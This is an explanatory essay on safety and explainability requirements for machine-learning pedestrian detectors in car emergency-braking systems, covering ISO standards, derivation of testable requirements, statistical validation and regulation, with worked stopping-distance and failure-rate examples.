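# Safe AI and explainable AI as requirements for machine-learning components in critical automotive systems

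## The two requirements and the learned component they apply to

Cars increasingly contain machine-learning (ML) components, which are parts of the vehicle's software that get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Engineers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the component until its outputs fit them. Such components recognise lanes, road signs, other vehicles and people. Once their outputs help to brake or steer the car, two requirements apply. SafeAI is the goal that the component's behaviour stays within bounds that keep the vehicle's risk acceptable. Explainable AI (XAI) is the goal that people can understand why the component acts as it does, and the term also covers the methods used to achieve this. A component can meet either requirement without the other, although researchers and funding bodies tend to mention them together.

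### Where the learned part sits

Classical driving software is a chain of modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, perception turns sensor data into objects with positions and speeds, prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Neural networks often do the perception, while conventional software has more often done the planning, as Rueß and Burton observed in *Safe AI* (2022). Engineers like the chain because they can debug or replace one module at a time.

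Problems arise at the interfaces between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of perception modules tuned to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. A detector can improve its score by getting better at detecting distant pedestrians who will never come near the car. End-to-end driving addresses this by training the parts together for the final driving behaviour. In the extreme case, a single network turns camera pixels into steering commands, leaving no separate pedestrian detector to inspect.

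Deployed systems fall somewhere in between. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules, including one for pedestrian detection, to a few large models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that the model in Waymo's commercial fleet was trained end to end, much like Tesla's. But Waymo's engineers deliberately kept some readable structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model still outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can check them while the car drives. A separate layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is itself AI-based, so its own trustworthiness also has to be established.

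However the system is laid out, reviewers cannot read its learned component like ordinary code. In a conventional program, they can find the line that decides when to brake. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose coefficients, called weights, are set during training, and no line in it states what counts as a pedestrian. Markus Borg, a software researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, says a modern network can have up to hundreds of millions of weights. He notes that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two techniques from the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, do not directly apply to neural networks.

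The learned component also lacks a conventional specification. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from a German competence cluster for transport safety, locates the specification in the labels on the training data. If annotators drew boxes around pedestrians but not around wheelchair users, the network learned from that omission, which may not appear in any requirements document.

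### A car at 50 km/h

Take a car with a forward camera and a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose that half a second passes between the moment a person comes into view and the moment the brakes bite, and that the brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

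*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/16 ≈ 6.9 + 12.1 ≈ 19 m.

Each further 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. If the person is standing exactly 19 metres away, an extra 100 milliseconds means the car hits them at about 17 km/h instead of stopping in time, and an extra half second means it hits them at about 38 km/h. A detector that processes ten images a second adds 100 milliseconds of delay if it misses the person in one image.

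*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for country roads that closely resembles this one but exists only in simulation. A radar finds objects ahead, and the software computes the time to collision. A neural network then decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and a further check rejects out-of-distribution inputs (images unlike those in the training data). If the network identifies a pedestrian and the check accepts the image, the system applies full braking.

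The team identified two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as barely controllable. Making the detector more sensitive therefore reduces the risk of missing a pedestrian but increases the risk of ghost braking.

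Their trust in the driver is questionable. Rueß and Burton, who also use emergency braking as their example, argue that the system has to work without human help because people cannot react fast enough. Whether a driver could react in time depends largely on when the system acts. SMIRK's network has to recognise pedestrians once a collision is less than four seconds away, or 56 metres at 50 km/h. An attentive driver may well brake in that time, but at 19 metres only 1.4 seconds remain.

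### What "within bounds" means

By Rueß and Burton's informal definition, emergency braking is safe if it prevents all but a tolerable number of accidents in prescribed situations. Bounded behaviour always means staying within a stated limit under stated conditions. For a driving function, those conditions make up its operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed it for.

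They also give a formal version. Let *S* be the set of known safe states, called the safety envelope, and let *EB* be the braking function. The requirement is *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking that begins in *S* never leaves *S*. In the running example, *S* would contain the combinations of speed and gap from which the car can still stop. Applying the formula is harder than stating it, because someone has to know *S* and the car has to determine which state it is in using the network whose reliability is in doubt.

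Examining the network alone also cannot establish whether it is safe. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report from a week-long expert seminar that safety is a property of the system and that a "safety metric" for an ML component is a contradiction in terms. For example, a detector that reliably finds people out to 50 metres gives a car more than enough distance to stop at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, with the same delay and brakes, the car needs 62 metres to stop, so the same detector is dangerous.

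Automotive engineers use two standards that cover different ways such a system can go wrong. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in the electrical and electronic systems. For example, a memory fault might freeze the camera image, so that the detector keeps processing an image of an empty road after a child has walked onto it. The usual remedies for such faults are fault detection, redundancy and switching to a safe state.

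A network can fail to recognise a person in front of the car even when the camera delivers a sharp picture and the processor computes every step correctly. Such failures concern the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO 21448 defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). Unlike ISO 26262, which deals with deviations from the intended function, ISO 21448 does not assume that the function itself is safe. It distinguishes a weakness in the system from the triggering condition that activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road caused the mistake.

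A failure much like the missed pedestrian has happened on a test track. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested cars for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety under different road lighting and with dummies in different clothing. Ionescu (2025) reported in *Study* that cars from Honda and Mazda did not stop for a dummy in reflective strips, which make people visible to human drivers. A test designer relying on intuition would not expect safety clothing to make a pedestrian harder to detect.

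Pedestrian braking systems still help on average. Carrier Management (2025) cites earlier research by the institute in which they cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, though they had a negligible effect on dark roads. In night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, summarised in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the avoidance rate rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. High-visibility clothing helped some of the newer cars but made others fail to detect the pedestrian completely. A tester can observe whether a car stopped, but needs some way to inspect the system to find out why.

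### Five notions of understanding

Looking inside a learned component can mean several things, and people who demand it often do not say which they want. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) separates five notions that the literature tends to use interchangeably. A single braking decision can illustrate the differences. A man steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead, the detector registers him, and the car stops with six metres to spare.

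Interpretability is a property of the system itself. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the causal process that produced it. Unlike the neural network, a detector made of a dozen rules about height, width and movement would be interpretable.

Explainability is the weaker requirement, since the component only has to accompany its output with a second output in the form of an explanation. The detector might deliver, along with its brake signal, a saliency map, a copy of the image coloured by how much each region contributed. If the man's legs light up, an engineer will find that reassuring, but Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that such an explanation may not reflect the causal chain that produced the output.

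Justifiability does not depend on the network's inner workings. A decision is justifiable if someone can show why it was good by an agreed standard. This decision is easy to justify because a man stood in the car's path, the car was 1.8 seconds from hitting him, and it needed 19 of the 25 metres to stop. The same justification would hold if the network had reacted to the van's shadow, but the decision would then have been right by luck, and the network might not react to a man near a van that casts no shadow.

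Traceability requires that an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. In a system like SMIRK, the auditor can follow the time-to-collision calculation and the brake command step by step, but not the network's reasoning. The auditor could replay the network's arithmetic exactly and still not understand how it reached its output. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that size alone can make a system impossible to trace, even when every step is readable.

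Transparency is the broadest of these notions and is not a property of the algorithm alone. It comes from documentation, standards and risk assessments, together with any explanations. For the braking decision, it would include a record of the training images, the operational design domain, and a plain warning about reflective strips if the maker knows of the problem.

### Who is asking

Which of these is useful depends on who is asking and when. An engineer at the manufacturer wants to know why the detector missed the dummy in reflective strips so she can change the training data or the design. She has weeks to investigate, full access to the network and the skill to read a saliency map. Above all, she needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, because she will spend money based on it.

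An independent assessor has to decide whether the evidence justifies putting the car on the road. The SMIRK team had this assessor in mind when they discussed interpretability. An assessor may care less about any single decision than about whether the detector responds to people themselves or to some quirk of the training images that correlates with their presence.

An explanation might help the driver before the trip, but not during the stop, because the car comes to a standstill about 2.2 seconds after the man appears. ISO considers the user's proper understanding of a function and its limitations essential to safety, and a driver who knows that the system is weak on dark roads will watch them more closely. Reliance that matches what the system can do is called calibrated trust.

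Investigators trying to establish the causes of a crash and who is liable depend on what the car recorded, so someone must have decided years earlier what to store. Troubitsyna and colleagues also list senior management, the media and the public as audiences for explanations, and report no consensus on the minimum explanation any audience should get.

### How the two goals came to be paired

CSER's *SafeAI 2019* (2019) records a general workshop on AI safety called "SafeAI", held in early 2019 at the AAAI conference in Honolulu. SAIAD's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2019) announced an automotive version for that June in Long Beach, at one of the main computer-vision conferences. The workshop was for a field that had reached the limits of conventional analysis in complex traffic and was turning to neural networks whose inner workings were opaque. About 150 people came.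 SAIAD's *2nd Workshop on Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2020) gave the second edition's subject as the intersection of autonomous driving, safety-critical AI and interpretability. The organisers were members of a German publicly funded project on proving the safety of perception networks. Interpretable and explainable networks still come first in the topic list of SAIAD's *Call for Papers* (2026).

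These were mostly engineers who wanted to see inside a network so they could argue that it was safe. People who study how drivers use cars had a different interest in explanation. The *Explainable AI in Automated Driving Workshop* (2019), held in Utrecht at a conference on automotive user interfaces, took the perspective of human interaction and focused on what kind of explanation people need. These different interests are much of the reason the term XAI covers both saliency maps and dashboard messages.

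The SafeTRANS roadmap names both goals in its title. Its contributors, including people from Bosch, Volkswagen and ZF, first wrote it for the German research ministry in December 2021, and SafeTRANS published it two years later. The roadmap gives two different accounts of which goal comes first. The overview starts with safety, stating that "Explainability assumes system safety" and complements it with ways to explain what the system does. The chapter on explainability describes the lack of insight into a network's decisions as a key obstacle to using it in safety-critical applications, and raises the question of how anyone could trust such decisions without knowing the reasons. On that view, explanation is needed to achieve safety.

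### Taking the goals apart

SMIRK comes closest to testing the first view. Its network does not explain its outputs, and the team gave interpretability only medium priority, compared with high priority for reliability. The team still assembled a complete safety case for the learned component, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument holds, the detector is safe even though it is opaque. The safety case contains 34 items, including requirements, data specifications, test results and the log of erroneous behaviour.

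The safety case holds only under very narrow conditions, though. The team chose a minimal operational design domain, worked in a simulator, and warn that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found that synthetic images limit what one can conclude about ghost braking in particular, because the simulator supplies a limited range of non-pedestrian objects. SMIRK therefore shows that a safety case without explanations is possible, but not that one would hold for driving on city streets.

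Kuznietsov and colleagues take the stricter position that driving cannot fully rely on black boxes, because these cannot currently be certified for safety, and they call XAI essential. Part of this disagreement is about whether the detector stays within its bounds and whether anyone can know that beforehand, which are separate questions. Explanations don't change how the detector behaves on the road, but they may provide evidence beforehand of whether it will stay within its bounds, if tests alone leave too much uncertain.

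A component can also be explainable but unsafe. For example, a detector might classify an object as a pedestrian only if it is taller than 1.2 metres and moving. Anyone can read this rule, and the detector is interpretable and traceable by Kuznietsov and colleagues' definitions, but it misses every small child and every adult standing still. A readable braking rule can be unsafe too. A rule to brake when the gap falls below *v*²/2*a* would start braking at 12.1 metres when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. If the rule omits the half-second delay before the brakes act, the car would travel 6.9 metres before slowing and hit the pedestrian at 38 km/h. ISO calls such a defect an insufficiency of specification, and the standard gives the example of a cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance leaves the car too close to the one in front.

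Readability made this system's mistakes easy to find, though it did not make the system safe. A reviewer would catch both mistakes by hand in an afternoon. If a neural network had the same blind spot for children, the reviewer would first have to think of testing for it, and would then need test images of children. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work showing that pedestrian detectors are biased towards missing children and people with darker skin.

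## Writing the two requirements so that they can be tested

A reviewer can judge whether a detector misses small children too often only if a requirement states the highest acceptable miss rate at given distances and in given light. Engineers derive such a requirement by starting with the harm they want to prevent and working out numerical limits that a developer can test a network against. Requirements for explanations need to be derived in the same way.

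### From the hazard to the detector

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the scoping stage, engineers write down what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. In the requirements stage, they translate this into terms a developer can use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, expect at least two types of requirement here, one for performance and one for robustness, which is the range of conditions over which that performance must hold.

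Clause 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the same step, and Hawkins (2025) summarises its rules in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Every refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement from the vehicle, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of failure. Someone must also justify why meeting it would achieve the vehicle's requirement or prevent the failure. If the component meets a requirement only in some conditions, its developers must report this to the people designing the rest of the car.

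Neither document gives engineers a method for finding the hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves that to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the AI work begins only once requirements for the whole system exist. The older standards may not provide all of these requirements, however. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), they do not supply the error rates that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from, at least for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but can prompt the driver to take over.

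In the running example, the hazard is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. The safety goal, which is the top-level requirement on the vehicle, is that the car brakes in time to avoid the collision. A second goal, that it does not brake hard without cause, limits how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose the operational design domain covers dry urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and the first goal applies to pedestrians who come into view at least 25 metres ahead. Without the 25-metre minimum, the goal would be impossible to meet, because the car needs 19 metres to stop even if the detector recognises the person in the first image.

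That leaves six metres to spare. At ten images a second the car covers 1.39 metres between images, so the detector can miss the person in four images running and the car will still stop. After a fifth miss, the car hits the person at about 14 km/h. If the car uses the measured distance to decide when to brake, a distance error also uses up some of this margin. An error of 50 centimetres leaves 5.5 metres, and four missed images need 5.56. The detector can then afford only three misses, so the requirement might read:

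*When a pedestrian in the car's path comes into view 25 metres ahead, in daylight and on a dry road, the detector shall report the person no later than the fourth image, with a distance error of at most 50 centimetres.*

The requirement still lacks a permitted failure rate. In a worked example, Hawkins calculates one for stop signs by dividing the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles by the number of signs a car meets in that distance. The same method can be used for pedestrians. If society accepted one such failure in 10 million kilometres, and a car had to brake hard for a pedestrian once in 50,000 kilometres, the detector could fail in one encounter out of 200. Both figures are invented for illustration, and the real ones would be hard to get.

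### Where published numbers come from

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, give a reason for every number in a similar chain. Their car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is using it. The detector must identify people on or within a metre of the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, miss any one person in no more than one image out of five, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. They allow missed images because computing power is limited, and the next component in the chain ignores changes that last for a single image. They judged that 50 centimetres leaves a sufficient safety margin.

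The 50-metre distance is based on comfortable braking from 60 km/h on a damp road, with an assumed deceleration of about 20 km/h per second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and travels only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow for 1.5 seconds of travel before the brakes act. That may be a sensible reserve, but the justification for the 50 metres does not include one. An assessor should ask about the extra distance, because an engineer who reuses the 50 metres at another speed needs to know how it was calculated.

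Engineers reuse such numbers. Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK, including the limit of one missed image in five. Gauerhof and colleagues' camera delivers 30 images a second and SMIRK's delivers ten, so each missed image delays SMIRK three times as long. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy within 80 metres came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked in simulation that it was adequate. ISO/PAS 8800 would not have given them a figure, because its introduction states that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk.

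Translating the requirements into a developer's metric can also go wrong. In the stop-sign example, the component must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of images, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres. Hawkins combines all three into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score rises when the detector finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes that overlap better with the true ones. But the same overlap in an image can mean different errors in metres for near and far signs. Hawkins therefore asks engineers to calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. An assessor would also want evidence that any position error over 1.2 metres comes with an overlap too poor for the score, because a detector that breaks the limit and still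 passes the score is dangerous.

Paterson and colleagues describe two ways to check the requirements before anyone trains a network. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them. For the running example, engineers could simulate a detector that always reports on the fourth image with a 50-centimetre error and see whether the car stops.

### Three kinds of bound

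Requirements on a learned component can limit every output, the probability of an error, or the consequence for the vehicle. These are easy to confuse, as in SMIRK's specification, where one requirement is that the detector identifies pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once a collision is less than four seconds away. Read literally, this limits every output, so a single missed pedestrian would violate it. The more detailed requirements beneath it limit only the probability of an error, allowing the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. This may be a reasonable substitute, since no known detector finds every pedestrian, but it is a much weaker requirement.

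A bound on every output is useful where engineers can state the conditions precisely. They might require that no brightness change of up to 10% makes the detector lose a person it has found. One counterexample shows that the detector fails the requirement. However, the bound covers only the variations that somebody thought to describe, and nobody can describe every pedestrian this way.

Bounds on probability can cover a much wider range of situations, but their meaning depends on how the errors are distributed. If SMIRK's limit of 7% applied to each image in the running example and misses were independent, a detector at that limit would miss a person in four consecutive images about once in 42,000 encounters, far less often than the one in 200 permitted above. If the detector instead always missed people in reflective strips, who made up 7% of pedestrians, and found everyone else, it would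 still meet the limit but fail in one encounter out of 14. A tester could not distinguish these two detectors by counting missed images, because both would miss 7% of them.

One remedy is to write the requirement over a sequence of images. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) presents an example from clause 9 in which the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must stay below one in a million per hour. The inputs are too varied for anyone to calculate this probability reliably, so a second requirement is that the developers demonstrate sufficient diversity among pedestrians. "Sufficient" is no easier to test than "explainable" until someone specifies the groups of pedestrians and the number of examples required for each.

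A bound on the consequence applies to the whole car. For example, the car must never hit a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h in the stated conditions. This kind of bound is closest to what people care about, and the car can meet it by using radar or a second camera to make up for the detector's mistakes. But a developer who has only the network and a set of images cannot test it.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that a lane-keeping car's probability of leaving the safe area stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. It derives from this that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. Each requirement on the ML component follows a template that specifies the metric, threshold, number of inputs covered, permitted probability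 of failure and confidence. The network's final targets include finding more than 91% of lane markings and being correct in more than 99.5% of its reports.

The traceability is a real advance, but the arithmetic in the middle is weak. To allow for errors that persist from one image to the next, the team assume that failure becomes more likely over time by a factor of 1.05, and conclude that the failure rate per image must stay below 0.027. That figure can be reproduced by assuming that each failure raises the probability of the next by 5%. Starting from 0.027, however, the result exceeds one about halfway through the 143 images, so it cannot be a probability. The limit corresponds to an accuracy of 97.3%, but the team settle on 88.9% as a practical lower bound, citing other safeguards in the system and validation results. Readers can find these problems because the team wrote down each step,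 which is a good reason to do so.

### What counts as a pedestrian

All of these requirements contain the word "pedestrian". *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites work that describes this concept as inherently unspecifiable. It also describes an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their own earlier labels. The paper recommends partial specification, which means specifying what can be specified and monitoring the rest while the car drives.

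Much of what can be specified goes into requirements on the data. SMIRK's bounding boxes must enclose the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The team limited the requirement to people in an upright pose, so it doesn't cover someone lying on the road. Their simulator offered men, women, boys and male road workers, but no girls. For the stop signs, Hawkins asks for images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage, at several levels each. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, before excluding those that cannot occur. A tester can go through such a list and find the combinations that have no images.

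### An explanation requirement that can fail

"The detector shall be explainable" is not a testable requirement, because a developer could attach a saliency map to each output and claim to have met it, even if the map is unfaithful or nobody can use it. The SMIRK team call interpretability vital for any system of this kind, but none of the 12 safety, performance and robustness requirements on the detector in their specification mentions it.

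Developers can start from Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800, which lists explainability among the safety-related properties of AI systems. They therefore have to consider whether a shortcoming in explainability calls for a safety requirement. Mickle and Nelson reproduce the list, which assigns robustness and reliability to the model and the system but explainability to the process. This suggests that the requirement should fall less on the network than on how people develop and investigate it. Clause 9 also mentions requirements on interfaces that make verification easier, for instance for explainability. To explain a missed detection, an engineer needs the car to provide the image and the detector's internal values.

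A testable version has to state who must be able to answer which question, how soon, and what makes the answer correct. For the running example it could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Who | Question | Time allowed | Test of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did the detector miss this dummy? | Five working days | Changing only the named cause restores detection in at least 9 of 10 replays |
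| Assessor | Does the detector respond to people, or to something that tends to appear with them? | Before approval | The assessor sorts 20 detectors, half of them with a planted flaw, with at most two errors |
| Driver | In which conditions may the car fail to brake for a pedestrian? | Before the first trip | At least 90 of 100 new owners pick out dark roads from a list |
| Investigator | Did the detector report the person, and did the car act on the report? | Two days after receiving the data | The answer is right for at least 19 of 20 staged crashes |

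A team can fail any of these. Suppose the engineer blames the reflective strips for a miss. Her colleagues edit the recorded images to make the strips look like plain cloth, change nothing else, and run the detector again. If it still misses the dummy, the explanation was wrong, however plausible the saliency map looked. They should also test an edit to another patch of similar size, because a detector that recovers after any small change was probably just close to its threshold.

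The recordings an investigator needs can raise privacy problems because they show people in the street. Under clause 9, engineers should consider the side effects of regional privacy rules such as the EU's data protection regulation. Answering the driver's question requires no access to the network.

How strict the engineer's test should be depends on what "cause" means. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 testable criteria for explanations from AMLAS and the three ISO documents, spread over seven stages of a system's life. One criterion, for hazard identification, requires the explanation to contain a directed path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 describes such a chain, in which a triggering condition activates a weakness and the resulting error spreads through the system. A ranked list of influential features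 would not meet the criterion, because it does not show what leads to what.

The criteria depend partly on interpretation, as Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge, because the standards state outcomes and do not prescribe methods. Where a standard requires causal analysis, they take this to mean that the explanation must predict what would happen if someone changed the condition. An assessor could read the same clause as requiring only a well-reasoned account, which would allow more kinds of explanation. The stricter reading seems right for a missed pedestrian, since the engineer will intervene by changing the data or the design. But the project should write its reading into the requirement, or the developer and assessor may discover late that they read the clause differently. The criteria also cover only the kind of explanation, and an explanation of the right kind can still identify the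 wrong cause, so the table includes tests of the answers too.

### What the standards settle

ISO 26262 leaves gaps for ML because it assumes that people specify and write the software. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes an annex to these gaps, and in ISO's draft of August 2024 it adapts the parts of ISO 26262 on system and software development. Another annex covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, a problem that does not arise in ordinary programs with separate functions. According to Hawkins's summary, testers should still derive test cases by analysing requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, trying boundary values and guessing likely errors. ISO 26262 still applies in full to hardware faults and conventional software defects.

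Annex D of ISO 21448 covers the implications of machine learning, but the standard's main contribution to explanations is the search for triggering conditions. Priyadershi and colleagues derive two of their criteria from it: an explanation should help to list such conditions, and after an incident it should help to establish whether the trigger was already known. Neither criterion requires anyone to be able to follow the network's reasoning step by step.

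ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI, but it focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use. The draft's annex on development measures has entries on saliency maps and interpretable internal features. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for guidance that is not binding.

The document is due for replacement. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, then abandoned a plan to reissue it as a specification in two parts. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements that apply to any technology. Later parts will cover machine learning and other specific methods.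 Both projects were at the earliest stage of committee work, so a project starting now will have to use the 2024 text.

DIN has announced two reports, both begun in June 2026, that may help sooner. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is to include worked applications, and the other report is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A new edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was a working draft in March 2026.

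ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems. It replaces an earlier technical report, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, so it is more relevant to a robotaxi than to a human-driven car with an emergency-braking assistant. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance for all industries. Mickle and Nelson expect a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to replace it.

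### What the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary, but a car must meet legal requirements before its maker can sell it. For emergency braking, these requirements mostly limit outcomes. UN Regulation No. 152 includes tests in which a dummy crosses the road, and limits the speed at which the car may hit it. The US standard FMVSS 127, as issued by the road safety agency NHTSA in 2024, requires new light vehicles from September 2029 to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. These tests check whether the car hits the dummy or how fast it does so, which means a maker can pass them with a completely opaque network.

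The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, but under Article 2 these do not apply directly to products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would delay the high-risk duties but keep this arrangement for cars. The Act's right to an explanation concerns decisions about people in areas such as hiring and credit, so a pedestrian could not use it to find out why a car failed to brake.

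Rules for automated driving require more evidence. The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems, which was scheduled for a vote in June 2026, centres on a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management and reports from cars in use. The existing UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires cars to record events such as activation, takeover requests and the start of emergency manoeuvres. Since January 2026, a mandatory Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, has required data recording in new types of car with automated driving systems. In the US, NHTSA orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

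These records can help an investigator establish what the car did and when. Under Regulation No. 157, for instance, the record must show that an emergency manoeuvre began, but it need not show how the network classified the obstacle. To answer the engineer's question in the table, a maker will have to record more than that regulation requires.

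## Showing before release that the component stays within its bounds

In the running example, the detector may fail in at most one encounter out of 200. Before selling the car, the manufacturer needs evidence that the trained network meets that limit. Engineers can test the network on a sample of realistic encounters and calculate how high its failure rate might still be, since no sample can include every encounter. They can also prove mathematically that the network's output stays within given bounds for every input in a defined set, but the proof does not cover a pedestrian who produces an input outside that set.

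### How many encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector fails in a share *p* of encounters, and testers stage *n* independent ones. The probability that it gets through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want to rule out any *p* at which a clean result would have a probability below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 200 therefore takes about 600 failure-free encounters, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

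ISO 21448 applies the same formula to distance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a car must cover a distance of −ln(α)/*A* without a hazardous event, where *A* is the acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is only just unacceptable. If the acceptable rate is one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres, the car must cover 30 million kilometres without one. The two calculations agree, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian once every 50,000 kilometres would do so 600 times in 30 million kilometres.

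If the detector misses someone, testers need about 950 encounters to show the same limit. Adding the other 350 after the miss gives the detector a second chance to pass, so one that fails in exactly one encounter out of 200 would pass with a probability of 7.6% instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out such extensions for this reason. A team can instead decide in advance to run the longer test and allow one miss. That is often worth the effort, because many good detectors fail the shortest test. One that fails in only one encounter out of 1,000 has a 45% chance of failing the test with 600 encounters, against 25% for the longer test.

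These results apply to one version of the software. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the usual models assume a constant failure rate, which an update can change. Retraining can alter weights throughout the network, so on the strictest reading the test count restarts at zero. Zhao and colleagues also describe a Bayesian method that gives some credit for earlier knowledge but assumes the worst case consistent with it.

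### Why video frames do not count separately

A camera that records ten images a second takes 20 images of a pedestrian in two seconds. These images show the same person in the same clothes against much the same background, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one image will probably miss them in the next. Statisticians correct for this by treating *m* images with correlation ρ as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation between misses is 0.8, the 20 images count as about 1.2 independent ones. A set of 1,500 such encounters then counts as roughly 1,850 independent tests, not 30,000, and the upper limit on the miss rate per image is about one in 600 instead of one in 10,000.

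An example from aviation shows how much a safety requirement can depend on the assumption that errors are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It may fail to confirm a sign in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. If misses are independent from one image to the next, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and stay within this limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%. If the network missed one sign in ten in all 12 images and detected the others in every image, it would still meet the 10% requirement, but the system would fail 500 times as often as permitted.

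Pai calculates that checking the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution. Filming a few hundred signs at length would yield that many images but far fewer independent samples, because many images would show the same sign.

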